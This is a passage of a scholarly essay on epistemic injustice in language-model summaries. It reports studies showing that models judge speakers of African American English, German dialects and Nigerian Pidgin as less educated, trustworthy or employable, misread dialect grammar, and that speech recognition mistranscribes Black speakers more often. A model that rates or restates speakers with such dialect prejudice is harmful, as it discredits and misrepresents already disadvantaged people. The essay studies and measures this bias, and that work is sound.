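Institutions can also keep using poor concepts that nobody defends. Hardalupas calls this epistemic calcification, in which a way of understanding the world hardens because people have built it into systems that are difficult to change. This differs from what Dotson calls resilience, in which a body of ideas survives by adapting. Hardalupas argues that AI makes medicine more prone to calcification, because developers have to settle on fixed categories to train a system and then want to sell the same system everywhere.

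The main example is a program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's future costs and treated them as a measure of need. Hospitals spend less on Black patients, so a Black patient was typically sicker than a white patient with the same score. Correcting this would have raised the share of recommended patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. Researchers removed 84% of the bias by changing what the program predicted. Hardalupas stresses that some bias remained and that patients still had no way to describe their needs in their own terms. But the 84% reduction also suggests that a calcified system can improve a great deal once somebody examines it.

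A summariser is less rigid than that program because it can write any word, and a new instruction can quickly change its vocabulary. Calcification is a bigger danger in the systems around it. If a clinic's software makes staff pick the patient's complaint from a menu, they have to record "kufungisisa" as "depression" or "other", however good the summary was. This can happen without anyone intending it. Calcification is a cause of contributory injustice, not a separate kind of wrong.

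Mollema worries about what happens to concepts over a longer period. He coined "generative hermeneutical erasure" for the gradual loss of a culture's ways of making sense of things as language models suppress differences between cultures' concepts. His example comes from the Akan people of Ghana, who speak of *okra*, which gives life to the body, and *ntoro*, a spiritual inheritance from the father. In July 2025 he asked ChatGPT what gives life to the body and how fatherhood shapes children, among other questions, and none of the answers mentioned the Akan ideas. He grants that a model needn't answer in Akan terms by default, but he fears that Ghanaians who rely on such answers will gradually stop using their own terms.

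Kay and colleagues' hermeneutical ignorance means misrepresenting a group's experience, which a single output can do, whereas erasure takes many. Mollema's test is also better evidence about how models answer questions than about how they restate accounts, because his questions contained no Akan words, while the Shona patient gave the model hers. A model dropping a word it has just read would be stronger evidence for his thesis than a model not using a word it was never given.

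Erasure doesn't require intent either. Mollema attributes it to the dominance of Western material in the training data, and he credits AI systems with a kind of agency but no intentions. However, one of his examples appears to involve a decision. The Chinese model DeepSeek declined to tell reporters who the dissident artist Ai Weiwei is. If someone arranged for that, it was deliberate censorship.

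### An order reported as a request

A restatement can keep every fact and concept in an account and still change what the speaker was doing. Suppose a tenant writes to the council, "Fix the damp before winter", and a model reports that she "would appreciate help with damp". She was entitled to demand the repair, but the council sees only a polite wish.

The philosopher Kukla discusses changes of this kind in *Performative Force, Convention, and Discursive Injustice* (2014). An utterance has a force as well as a content. Its force makes it an order, a request, a promise and so on, and depends partly on uptake, meaning how the audience takes the utterance. Discursive injustice occurs when members of a disadvantaged group systematically can't perform a kind of speech act that they are entitled to perform, especially when their attempts turn into something that weakens their position further.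 On this view, if the council treats the tenant's demand as a request, she has made a request, not a demand that the council misunderstood.

Ayala and Vasilyeva (2015) give a further example in *Explaining Injustice in Speech*. A non-native speaker makes a point at an academic talk and nobody takes it up. When a native speaker later makes the same point, a lively discussion follows. Ayala and Vasilyeva suggest that the audience heard the first attempt as an entreaty, a plea to be allowed into the conversation, and so never evaluated it as a contribution.

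Ayala and Vasilyeva disagree with Kukla about the cause of such distortions. Kukla thinks that if the distortions were regular enough to be conventions, speakers would learn to manage them. Ayala and Vasilyeva answer that people are often wrong about the conventions they follow. They imagine a planet where everyone believes that saying "no" is enough to refuse a sexual advance. But when members of one group say it, listeners take it as a refusal only if the speaker moves their antennae at the same time, and nobody has noticed this. The listeners are very skillfully applying the rule their society really follows, and they are neither prejudiced nor careless.

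Misreading may be the easiest way for a model to commit an injustice, because it requires neither a stereotype nor a refusal. A model trained on the records of a society that treats some people's demands as requests could learn to do the same, much as a newcomer would. The injustice would still depend on a difference in how the model treats groups. Language models often use phrases such as "expressed concerns", and one that softened every tenant's demand equally would do them all a disservice without disadvantaging any particular group.

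### The two accounts, change by change

Each restatement changes several things, and no single concept covers them all.

| In the account | In the restatement | Closest concept |
|---|---|---|
| "be messing" (a habit) | "is changing" | Misinterpretation, in Dominik's sense; Peet's interpretative injustice if a stereotype caused it |
| "messing with" (mischief) | "changing" | The same |
| A plain statement | "She claims" | Testimonial injustice, if prejudice caused it |
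| "kufungisisa" | "depression" | Contributory injustice, if someone chose to disregard her term |
| Burial rites left undone | "after a bereavement" | Ignorance, in Dominik's sense |
| No diagnosis | "Reports depression" | Misinterpretation; Peet's term needs a stereotype |

Dropping the habitual meaning of "be" is a plain case of reading one variety of English by the rules of another. Experiments would have to show how often models make this mistake. Contributory injustice fits it less well, because habitual "be" is grammar and not really a concept. Replacing "messing with" with "changing" is harder to classify. It would be an interpretative injustice if it resulted from the model treating her as likely to exaggerate, but not if the model writes every complaint in the flat style of a personnel file.

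Writing "claims" doesn't misread her account, since she did make a claim. The word only affects how far the reader trusts it. Ayala and Vasilyeva would call even this a change of force, because they explain lost credibility in general by the audience's failure to treat a remark as a proper contribution. That could be right if HR takes "claims" to mean that she has made an allegation and must prove it. Otherwise Fricker's concept is the simpler fit, and the view that misreading is the whole problem can't account for this word.

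The word "depression" in the Shona patient's summary could count as contributory injustice if the clinic knew about the problem and let it continue. If nobody knew, Dominik's term is the only one that clearly applies to her case, and Mollema's would apply to the effect of many such summaries. The summary also omits the burial rites and implies that she blamed the death, an explanation she never gave. The omission alone would fall outside Peet's definition, which requires the hearer to attribute a message to the speaker, but the implied explanation meets that requirement. If she later tells another doctor that she has never complained of depression, her statement will conflict with her own record, which is the second of Peet's harms whether or not a stereotype produced it.

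### Whether the labels explain anything

A reader might fairly complain that there are too many names for getting someone wrong. Mollema's taxonomy lists fifteen kinds of epistemic injustice, five of them specific to generative AI, and doesn't include Peet's. Naming a kind doesn't explain why a model wrote "is changing", and the employee could object to her summary without knowing any of these names.

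The shared term "hermeneutical resources" is also vague. *What Are Hermeneutical Resources* (Ferguson 2025) objects that philosophers say these resources help people to know and communicate things, but don't say what makes them "hermeneutical" or in what sense they are "resources". This matters most for Dominik, whose definition depends on telling one group's resources from another's. That is hard to do when AAE and standard English share nearly all their words and many people speak both.

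Mollema admits a new kind to his taxonomy only if it has a "key differentiator", a feature that sets it apart from the others. This condition is easy to meet, since almost any two cases differ somehow. Peet has a better defense of his own term. He thinks we should classify these wrongs by their causes as well as their effects, because a solution to one may not work for another. By that standard, several of the terms are worth having. A developer can deal with a model's ignorance of habitual "be" by training and testing it on AAE, but that might not remove a stereotype about AAE speakers. Neither the training nor removing the stereotype would help at a clinic that has decided not to record patients' own words. The developer also has to check separately whether a model turns demands into requests, because a summary can do this even when every fact in it is right.

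There is less reason to treat generative hermeneutical erasure as a separate concept, because its cause is what Miragoli had already called epistemic conformism, and the remedies would be much the same. Mollema adds only a prediction about where this conformism will lead, and checking it would take years of records.

However, Dotson warns that people who set out to define epistemic oppression can end up perpetuating it. A closed list of recognised wrongs could do that by leaving no room for one that nobody has described yet. Carmita Wood's complaint, for example, matched nothing on the benefits office's list.

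## Do models judge speakers of some dialects less favourably?

Testimonial injustice and Peet's interpretative injustice both require a prejudice about a group, so a language model can commit them only if it has something like one. Asking a model directly doesn't settle whether it does, because developers train models not to disparage groups by name. Sociolinguists have long faced a similar problem with people, who may deny a prejudice that affects how they hear others speak.

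### The matched-guise test

In a matched-guise test, listeners hear the same content in two languages or dialects and judge the speaker's character, so any difference in their judgements should come from the way of speaking. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which listeners found a Black speaker less trustworthy and more criminal when the speaker gave an alibi in African American English (AAE) than in standard English.

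Hofmann and colleagues adapted the test for language models:

1. They took 2,019 tweets in AAE and a standard English translation of each. One of the AAE tweets begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream".
2. They put each tweet into an unfinished sentence, such as: A person who says "…" tends to be
3. They recorded the probability that the model gave to various adjectives as the next word.
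4. They compared the probabilities after the AAE tweets with those after the translations, using several wordings of the unfinished sentence.

A logarithm makes the comparison easy to average:

score = average of log( P(adjective | AAE text) / P(adjective | standard text) )

A score of 0 means that dialect makes no difference. If "lazy" had a probability of 0.0012 after the AAE tweets and 0.0010 after the translations (invented figures), the model would be 20% more likely to call the AAE speaker lazy, and the word's score would be log 1.2, or about 0.18.

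The prompt doesn't mention race. Speakers of different dialects also tend to talk about different things, so Hofmann and colleagues repeated the test with 2,000 unrelated tweets in each dialect and got similar results.

### Adjectives, jobs and verdicts

Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, using adjectives from a series of studies, begun in 1933, of how Americans stereotype racial groups. The adjectives that GPT-4 linked most strongly to speakers of African American English were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the prompt named African Americans instead, the top five were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". Hofmann and colleagues call the first set covert stereotypes and the second overt ones. In most of the models, the covert stereotypes were more negative than any the human studies had recorded, and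 the overt ones were more positive. Habitual "be", as in "My supervisor be messing with my hours", was enough by itself to evoke the covert stereotypes.

The models also linked AAE most strongly with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, and standard English with jobs such as professor, psychologist and economist. In imaginary trials where a tweet was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of AAE speakers and 62.1% of standard English speakers. When the prompt said that the defendant had committed murder, they chose death over life in prison for 27.7% of AAE speakers and 22.8% of standard English speakers. The rates themselves mean little, because a tweet about bad dreams is no basis for a conviction. But the defendants differed only in how they wrote, so the gaps of about 7 and 5 points reflect how the models treated dialect.

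Training on human feedback made the models' overt stereotypes more favourable but had no clear effect on the covert ones. This is a little like Fricker's example of the feminist who reacts badly to female candidates.

However, a model that completes a sentence is predicting text, and a historian of American racism could predict the same adjectives without sharing the prejudice. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), a study of which sources models prefer, also denies that a model gains preferences of its own by learning people's credibility preferences. The models' choices of jobs and verdicts are harder to attribute to knowledge of other people's prejudices, because those prompts asked for a decision about the speaker.

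### Newer models and other languages

Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, gave the same 2,019 pairs of tweets to Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, which did not include honesty. All three favoured standard English, but the effects were mostly small to moderate when the models were given one tweet at a time. Cohen's d, the average gap in ratings divided by how much the gap varies from pair to pair, was between 0.59 and 0.69 for "articulate" and below 0.2 for "determined".

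The effects grew when the models saw both tweets together, by about half on average for DeepSeek-V3. This is worrying if an employer has a model rank complaints against one another, but it matters less if the model summarises one complaint at a time.

The largest effects are for German dialects. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) paired 350 Wikipedia passages in seven dialects, including Bavarian and Low German, with standard German versions. Ten models then assigned adjectives to the two writers. On a scale from −1 to 1, GPT-5 Mini scored 1.0 for education, giving every word like "illiterate" to the dialect writer and every word like "scholarly" to the standard German writer. When recommending jobs, it scored 0.91, which means it recommended the dialect writer for the job needing less education about 95% of the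 time. A forced choice between two people exaggerates such differences, because even a slight preference produces the maximum score if it is consistent. Larger models were usually more biased than smaller ones from the same family, as Hofmann and colleagues had also found.

Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tested ten open-weight models on judgements about tenants, neighbours and roommates. They added two Nigerian varieties, the prestigious Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin, which many people look down on as broken English. Negative adjectives were more likely after AAE and Pidgin than after standard American English, but the effects were small (d = 0.18 for AAE and 0.12 for Pidgin). When the models judged tenants, "trustworthy" and "reliable" were less likely to follow AAE, which is directly relevant to credibility.

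It is hard to say whether the effect has shrunk since 2024, because these experiments used different scales and none tested the leading commercial models of late 2026. The effect persists, and GPT-5 Mini's scores are no reason to expect it to disappear in better models.

The contrast between overt and covert attitudes has held up less well. Bui and colleagues found that naming a dialect usually produced more bias than using it, and Kondapally and colleagues found that naming it produced about as much bias or more. The results may differ because Hofmann and colleagues' prompts named African Americans, whom developers have worked hard to stop models insulting, while the later researchers' prompts named dialects, which developers have probably thought about less.

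### Unusual text or a stigmatised group

A model might judge African American English less favourably because its training data contains less of it, rather than because of a prejudice about Black people.

Abdullah and Orji provide the best evidence for this explanation. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less accurately. It averaged 46 for Nigerian Standard English, 71 for standard American English, 195 for Pidgin and 243 for AAE, and models chose more negative adjectives for the varieties with higher perplexity. The correlation is 0.92, but it is based on only four varieties. A language model wrote the Nigerian sentences and two native speakers checked them, so the Nigerian Standard English may have been unusually easy for other models to predict.

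Some of the shifts in adjectives looked more like confusion than contempt. After Pidgin, "loud" and "quiet" both became more likely for roommates, and for tenants "reliable" rose more than "unreliable". When Abdullah and Orji replaced the dialects with trivial preferences, comparing "the person who likes red" with "the person who likes blue", the scores still changed, and dialect had only a modestly larger effect.

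Other evidence suggests that unfamiliarity is not the whole explanation. When Bui and colleagues garbled about half the words in standard German texts with typos, deletions and substitutions, the models still rated dialect writers less favourably than the writers of the garbled texts on every trait except friendliness. Hofmann and colleagues concluded from their own controls that neither a general bias against dialects nor one against all departures from standard English could adequately explain their results. They also found that larger models predict AAE better but show stronger covert stereotypes about its speakers, which is the opposite of what we would expect if unfamiliarity were the cause.

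The penalties also differ in content between dialects. In Abdullah and Orji's tenant screening, the adjectives that rose most were "unstable" and "shady" for AAE, and "corrupt" and "lazy" for Pidgin. Stereotypes about Black Americans and Nigerians can explain why a model would associate AAE with instability and Pidgin with corruption. Odd spelling can't, though unfamiliarity with the dialects probably accounts for some of the size of the effect.

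### Whether models believe some speakers less

A model could find the employee unsophisticated and still believe that her supervisor keeps messing with her hours. The obvious way to test credibility is to give a model the same statement in two dialects and ask how likely each version is to be true, but nobody seems to have published such a test. The closest experiments keep the wording the same and change the description of the speaker.

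In Arnold and colleagues' urn game, some models ignored reporters described as Black more often than those described as white. In the most extreme case, one configuration ignored a Black elementary-school boy in 77% of sessions, a white one in 17%, and a reporter with no description in 13%. But descriptions such as "left-handed" also made models ignore reporters more often, so part of the effect is a reaction to any personal detail. The rest of the effect may not show up in average trust. One model ignored a Black male professor in 27% of sessions and a white one in 10%, yet its average trust in the two was the same because it trusted the Black professor more whenever it assessed him.

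National origin can matter too. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 statements on 24 contentious topics. Agreement fell in all four when the prompt attributed the statements to "a person from China". The largest overall drop, about 6 points out of 100, was in the Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner, whose agreement on international relations fell by 24 points. In one case, its agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence was 85% when the statement was attributed to "a person" and 0% when the person was Chinese. The reason in its output was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. That is a strange reason to reject an argument, but it isn't quite the same as disbelieving the speaker. The statements were also opinions about public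 affairs, whereas the employee is describing what happens to her at work.

*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan 2026) tests a case closer to that of the Shona patient, who traced her distress to neglected burial rites. Six models read the records of two villagers who forecast the level of a river. One had been right in 18 weeks out of 20, the other in 10. Five of the models then gave noticeably more credit to the better forecaster's explanations of other events, such as the claim that conditions in the goat pens had caused a fever. When the better forecaster said that a river spirit supplied the forecasts, this advantage shrank by 5 to 18 points in all six models, although the record was just as good.

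A model that treated the Shona patient the same way might doubt what she said about her sleep or appetite because of what she said about the rites. However, Guan's results don't show a general bias against spiritual people. Most of the models judged an obscure New Age statement more credible from a spiritual leader than from a scientist, while people in 24 countries found it more credible from the scientist. Two models also discounted a forecaster who relied on an intuitive sense of the river about as much as one who relied on a spirit, so they may have been responding to the lack of a method anyone could check.

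The main contrary evidence is medical. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) gave 17 models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, cases of patients in pain. They varied the patient's race and sex, either stating them or signalling them through the patient's name. In the larger of their two studies, none of the 1,386 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons, and every difference in severity ratings was statistically equivalent to zero within a margin of one point on a ten-point scale. The results for opioids were less precise, and the smaller study could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points.

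This is good evidence that stating a patient's race doesn't always change a model's judgement, but weaker evidence about testimony. Young and Matthews prepared six of the cases themselves. The main versions of these described how patients behaved, such as pacing or guarding a limb, and left out the patients' ratings of their own pain. A model could therefore rate the pain without relying on the patient's word. None of the patients spoke in dialect, either.

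### "Claims" in clinical notes

Human note-takers use verbs like "claims" unequally. In *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility*, Beach, Harrigian and colleagues (2025) searched 13 million clinical notes from one American health system for words that cast doubt on patients. Fewer than 1% of the notes contained any, but the odds were 29% higher for Black patients than for white patients, after adjusting for factors such as age, insurance, addiction and severe mental illness. Black patients had 16% higher odds than white patients of being described with words that question their sincerity, such as "claims" and "insists", and 50% higher odds for phrases that question their competence, such as "poor historian", medical slang for someone who describes their own illness badly. Clinicians used fewer doubting words about Asian patients than about white patients.

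Beach and colleagues call this testimonial injustice. The notes can't show whether a doctor had good grounds for a particular doubt, but it is hard to think of good grounds that would produce this pattern across 12,000 clinicians.

*Race and Ethnicity and Clinician Linguistic Expressions of Doubt* used a broader definition and found language of doubt in most of 54,936 hospital admission notes, again more often when the patient was Black. For nearly 200 years, doctors have written that patients "complain" and "deny", and they may not consider the words disparaging. A model trained on such notes could learn to use this language, and to use it more often for Black patients.

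The central question for restatements is whether models express more doubt about speakers of some dialects when summarising what they said. Nobody seems to have tested this, but suitable tools exist. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) provides a checklist that reviewers use to record whether the original note contains stigmatising language, including "claims" and "insists", and then whether the model's summary does. *Application of CARE-SD text classifier tools* (2025) describes a program that detects sentences expressing doubt with 86% accuracy, though it misses about three in ten of them.

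Models can also err in the opposite direction. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) tested models on journalists' documents and found that the models restated attributed opinions as facts. For instance, a senator's view of TikTok became an uncontested statement about its dangers. A model that does this might write "Her supervisor is changing her hours", with no verb of saying, and give the employee more credibility than HR has reason to. If it did this more often for speakers of standard English, AAE speakers would be at a disadvantage even if every summary of their accounts used the neutral "says".

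The verb a model uses to restate an account can influence other models as well as people. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, models responded less strongly to information introduced by "Someone said that", and this recurred in three of four further configurations. *Artificial Intolerance* (2026) reports that stigmatising language in clinical notes, which it defines to include doubt, skews models' decisions about patients. If one model summarises HR complaints and another sorts them by priority, the first model's use of "claims" could lead the second to rank a complaint lower before anyone at HR has seen it.

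### From judging a speaker to restating her words

A model that links AAE with "suspicious" will not necessarily write "claims" when it summarises an AAE speaker's complaint, just as a court interpreter may think a witness shifty and still translate every word faithfully. In a matched-guise test, the model has to describe the speaker's character to finish the sentence. A summary of a complaint doesn't require such a description, so the association could do harm there only by changing the verb that reports what the speaker said. That verb also depends on the wording of the complaint, the instructions and the usual style of HR documents.

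There is evidence that a model's bias in one task doesn't reliably predict its bias in another. Surveys show that Germans tend to consider dialect speakers friendly. The models Bui and colleagues tested mostly reversed this stereotype when assigning adjectives, but followed it when making decisions. *VIBE* (2026), which tests models that respond to recorded speech, found that accent made about four times as much difference to their advice as to their reviews of job candidates.

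A bias can affect a model's answer even when nobody asks for an opinion of the speaker. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, found that signs of identity in how users write changed the medical advice and salary recommendations that models gave them. But recommending a salary involves a judgement about the person, which restating a complaint may not.

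The matched-guise test needs only a small change to measure restatements directly. A reporting verb is a predicted word like any other, so researchers could put it where the adjective was:

score = average of log( P("claims" | AAE complaint, "She") / P("claims" | standard complaint, "She") )

Researchers would need several hundred complaints in AAE speakers' own words, along with standard English versions that people fluent in both had checked for the same meaning. The prompt should ask for a summary and not mention credibility. Versions with typos would show whether the model was reacting to odd text, and standard English versions that mention the speaker's race would show whether it was reacting to the group. The researchers should run each prompt several times, since models often answer the same prompt differently, and Young and Matthews recommend comparing any gap with that background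 variation. In a separate session, the same models would rate how likely each complaint was to be true. If the complaints rated least likely to be true were also the ones summarised with "claims", that would give some support to the inference that models' judgments of speakers affect how they restate their accounts.

For models that don't reveal their probabilities, the researchers would have to count verbs. About 60 summaries for each dialect would usually be enough to detect a gap between 30% and 10%. But suppose models used doubting words as rarely as the clinicians Beach and colleagues studied, in about 0.8% of summaries of standard English, with odds 29% higher for AAE. The researchers would then need roughly 27,000 independent summaries for each dialect to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. HR staff could read a sample of the summaries without the originals and say which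 complaints they would investigate, which would show whether the verbs affect their decisions.

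## Do models misread what dialect speakers say?

A summary that introduces an AAE speaker's complaint with a neutral "says" can still get the complaint wrong. Even people whose job is to write down exactly what a witness says make such mistakes, and their error rates give some idea of what to expect from a model.

### Court reporters in Philadelphia

Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues (2019), in *Testifying While Black*, found that Philadelphia's court reporters often could not transcribe everyday AAE accurately or show that they had understood it. Jones and Kalbfeld describe the experiment in a shorter account with the same title. They tested 27 reporters, about a third of the city's official pool. Nine native speakers of AAE recorded 83 sentences taken from real speech. The reporters heard each sentence twice, at a good volume, followed by ten seconds of silence. They had to transcribe the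 sentence and paraphrase it in "classroom English".

Court reporters in Philadelphia must be certified as 95% accurate, and they are tested mainly on the speech of lawyers and judges. On the African American English (AAE) sentences, they transcribed 82.9% of the words correctly and 59.5% of the sentences without any errors. In 31% of the sentences, their errors changed who did something, what they did, or when or where they did it. When they paraphrased the sentences, which isn't part of their job, they were correct only 33% of the time.

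One of the sentences was "he don't be in that neighborhood", which means that he isn't usually there. A reporter wrote it down as "We going to be in this neighborhood" and paraphrased it as "We are going to be in this neighborhood." The original statement could have been somebody's alibi, but the reporter's version describes the speaker's own plans.

In some cases a reporter transcribed every word correctly and still got the paraphrase completely wrong, so mishearing doesn't explain all of the errors. These cases are the closest human equivalent to a model misreading a typed complaint.

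Most of the published errors don't look like the result of a stereotype, although many of the reporters assumed from the voices that the speakers were criminals. A reporter who turned "He a delivery man" into "he's Larry, man" had failed to follow the sentence. Black reporters, who also distanced themselves from the speakers, did not do significantly better than white ones. Most of the errors therefore don't seem to be cases of Peet's interpretative injustice, which requires a prejudicial stereotype behind the misreading. Prejudice may still help explain why the certificate doesn't test anyone on AAE.

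Misreading a single point of grammar can change what a court thinks happened. Jones and Kalbfeld mention an appeal that involved the words "he finna shoot me". A judge held that the sentence had no clear tense because it lacked a form of "to be", so it might have been about the past. But AAE speakers can leave out "is", not "was", so the sentence means "he is about to shoot me".

Alger (2021) argues in *More Than What Meets the Ear* that errors like these can violate the right to due process, because an appeal court relies on the transcript. They can also damage a witness's credibility. Rachel Jeantel testified in AAE at the trial of George Zimmerman, who had shot and killed her teenage friend Trayvon Martin. She had to defend herself against a statement in the transcript of her earlier deposition. According to Jones and two other linguists who studied it, she had never made that statement.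 The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported that a juror later said Jeantel seemed to feel inadequate because of her education and communication skills.

### From speech to transcript

Many accounts reach a language model as transcripts produced by speech recognition software. AI systems that draft doctors' notes usually work this way. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* describes the transcript as the main text from which the model writes the note, and warns that the software can mix up the speakers, so that a doctor's question is recorded as the patient's statement.

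Researchers usually measure the software's mistakes by word error rate:

word error rate = (words replaced + words left out + words added) / words actually spoken

Word error rate treats every word as equally important. Suppose the software drops "be" from "My supervisor be messing with my hours". The error rate is only 1/7, or about 14%, but the sentence no longer says that the supervisor does this habitually. Since AAE speakers can leave out "is", "My supervisor messing with my hours" means that he is doing it at the moment. The language model receives only the transcript, so no instruction to it can restore the habitual meaning. *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English* (2025) cites earlier evidence that habitual "be" raises error rates. Pronunciation also causes errors, because AAE speakers often drop the last consonant of a cluster, pronouncing "cold" like "coal".

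In the best-known study of the racial gap, from 2020, Allison Koenecke and colleagues at Stanford tested five companies' speech recognition systems on more than 2,000 samples from recorded interviews. On average, the systems got 35% of Black speakers' words wrong and 19% of white speakers', according to Stanford News' *Stanford researchers find that automated speech recognition is more likely to misinterpret black speakers*. The gap remained when the two groups said the same words. The worst failures were even more unequal, with at least half the words wrong in over 20% of Black speakers' samples and in fewer than 2% of white speakers', according to Stanford Engineering's *Automated speech recognition systems often misinterpret black speakers*.

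Software has improved greatly since then, but not equally for everyone. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) ran nine openly available systems on about 26,000 recordings of Americans reading from the same set of sentences. All nine made the most errors with Black speakers. The most accurate, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, had an error rate of 8.5% for Black speakers and 2.8% for white speakers. Both rates are far below those of 2020, though reading aloud is also easier to transcribe than an interview. The ratio between them has risen from less than two to one to about three to one. OpenAI's Whisper-large-v3 had the smallest absolute gap, 10.2% against 9.4%, a difference too small to be statistically reliable.

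Everyone read the same sentences, so this experiment measures the effect of voice and pronunciation but not of AAE grammar. The gap would probably be wider if people spoke in their own words.

Whisper did much worse with Indian accents. In 511 recordings of Indian-accented English, Whisper-large-v3 added nearly ten words for every hundred spoken. The five systems built around a pretrained language model added about three or fewer, and their racial gaps were no worse than those of the older systems. When one speaker said "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys", Whisper transcribed this as "perhaps we should just go and see what happens". This mistake is harmless, but a summariser that received the second sentence would have no sign that it was wrong, whereas gibberish might prompt someone to check.

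Newer systems have not consistently narrowed the gap between standard English and other accents. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. Each set compared standard American or British English with the accent that the systems handled worst. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points for Irish English to 26 for Vietnamese English, and it shrank reliably over the years in only two of the eight sets. For some accents, a new system was as much as 65 points worse than an older one. Metzger and colleagues blame the tests that developers choose. Only 12 of the 61 evaluations in the developers' own reports covered variety of accent at all, so a system could get worse for a minority accent without its developers noticing.

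Jamaican Patois, which many linguists consider a language in its own right, shows both how bad the results can be and how much targeted work can achieve. *TRIDENT* (2025), a proposal for handling emergency calls in the Caribbean, reports an experiment in which Whisper Large got 89% of the words wrong. A smaller version of Whisper, after further training on Patois, got 30% wrong. The researchers who ran the experiment also fitted a formula to their results:

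word error rate = 158.06 × M^(−0.255) × D^(−0.269)

Here M is the size of the model and D is the amount of training data in Patois. *TRIDENT* concludes that more data helps more than a bigger model, but the exponents are nearly equal. Doubling the data cuts errors by about 17%, compared with about 16% for doubling the model. Hardly any recordings existed, which is a better reason to collect them.

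Medical recordings are hard for these systems to transcribe, whoever is speaking. *Decoding disparities* tested several systems on conversations between nurses and patients at home, and found that all of them transcribed white patients more accurately than Black patients. With Amazon's general transcription service, the median error rate was 50% for Black patients and 33% for white patients, according to the review *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era*.

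A language model can repair a bad transcript from context, but not reliably. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, researchers staged consultations in which an interpreter made scripted mistakes. More than half of the mistakes appeared in the notes written by two companies' products. Mistakes in interpreting the Spanish-speaking patient got through more often than mistakes in interpreting the English-speaking clinician. The study concerned interpreters, not dialects, but in both cases the note-taking model has only the faulty version to work from.

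### Rewriting AAE in standard English

Typed accounts can't be misheard, so they test more cleanly whether a model understands a dialect. Deas, Grieser and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation*, collected 346 short AAE texts from tweets, Reddit, interviews, song lyrics and focus groups about grief. Four AAE speakers wrote standard English versions. The researchers had GPT-3, ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Google's Flan-T5 translate in both directions, and the AAE speakers rated a sample of 100 texts, with their translations, on five-point scales.

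The models' standard English generally sounded more human than their AAE, but it matched the original less well in meaning and tone. This is worrying for restatements, because a reader who sees only the fluent standard English has no sign that the meaning or tone has changed. The models often removed swear words, but that could not account for the loss of meaning, which also occurred in texts that had no swear words.

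One text read "been wilding since a juvi, she was a good girl". The human version was "I was wild since I was a juvenile; she was a good girl." ChatGPT wrote "I have been behaving recklessly since my time in juvenile detention", replacing the speaker's reference to his youth with one to time in custody. A stereotype of Black men as criminals could produce this error, but so could ordinary vocabulary, because "juvie" is common American slang for juvenile detention. Peet's definition would cover only the first explanation, and a single translation can't show which is right.

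Models also misread AAE sentences that have nothing to do with crime. In AAE, "it" can mean "there", so "It used to be broken controllers" means that there used to be broken controllers. GPT-4 rendered it as "It used to be that controllers would break", and none of the models read this construction correctly. AAE speakers can also use a phrase containing the N-word to mean "I" or "me". When one speaker referred to himself this way, GPT-4 took him to be talking about someone else. This mistake changes who did what in a witness's or complainant's account. Some of the Philadelphia court reporters made it too, turning a sentence that meant "I got home a long time ago" into "He got home".

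Deas and colleagues also found that the models seemed to interpret "ain't", double negatives and habitual "be" correctly. So a model that turns "be messing" into "is changing" may well interpret "be" correctly but drop the habitual meaning when rewording the sentence. *Analysis of LLM as a grammatical feature tagger for African American English* (2025) gives some reason for caution. It asked models whether sentences contained habitual "be" or multiple negation. The models showed promise compared with a simpler baseline, but unrelated features of the text influenced their answers.

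Many of these errors plausibly occur because models see little AAE in training. Deas and colleagues cite an estimate that only 0.07% of the documents in C4, a large collection of web text used for training, reflect AAE.

More recent evidence on translation is encouraging, though it comes from a study with another purpose. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to translate 17,479 AAE tweets into standard English. Three native AAE speakers checked whether the meaning was equivalent in 2,000 examples, and all three agreed with one another on 91.3% of them. The researchers considered the translations good enough to use in the rest of the study. If they were right, a fairly cheap model can now restate most short AAE texts accurately when asked to translate them. However, a tweet is much easier to restate than a rambling twenty-minute interview, and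 summarising also requires the model to decide what to leave out.

### Replies to ten varieties of English

How a model treats a speaker involves more than whether it understands them. In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) sent GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 informal messages in ten varieties of English: standard American, standard British, AAE, and the Englishes of India, Ireland, Jamaica, Kenya, Nigeria, Scotland and Singapore. Native speakers of each variety rated the replies, 879 examples in all, on five-point scales.

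When GPT-3.5 simply replied, raters judged its answers to the eight less prestigious varieties 9% worse at comprehension than its answers to the standard ones, as well as 15% more condescending, 19% more stereotyping and 25% more demeaning. Jamaican and Singaporean speakers noticed the condescension most. Unexpectedly, the replies to AAE did not seem more stereotyping than those to standard English, and replies to the eight varieties seemed slightly more respectful on average.

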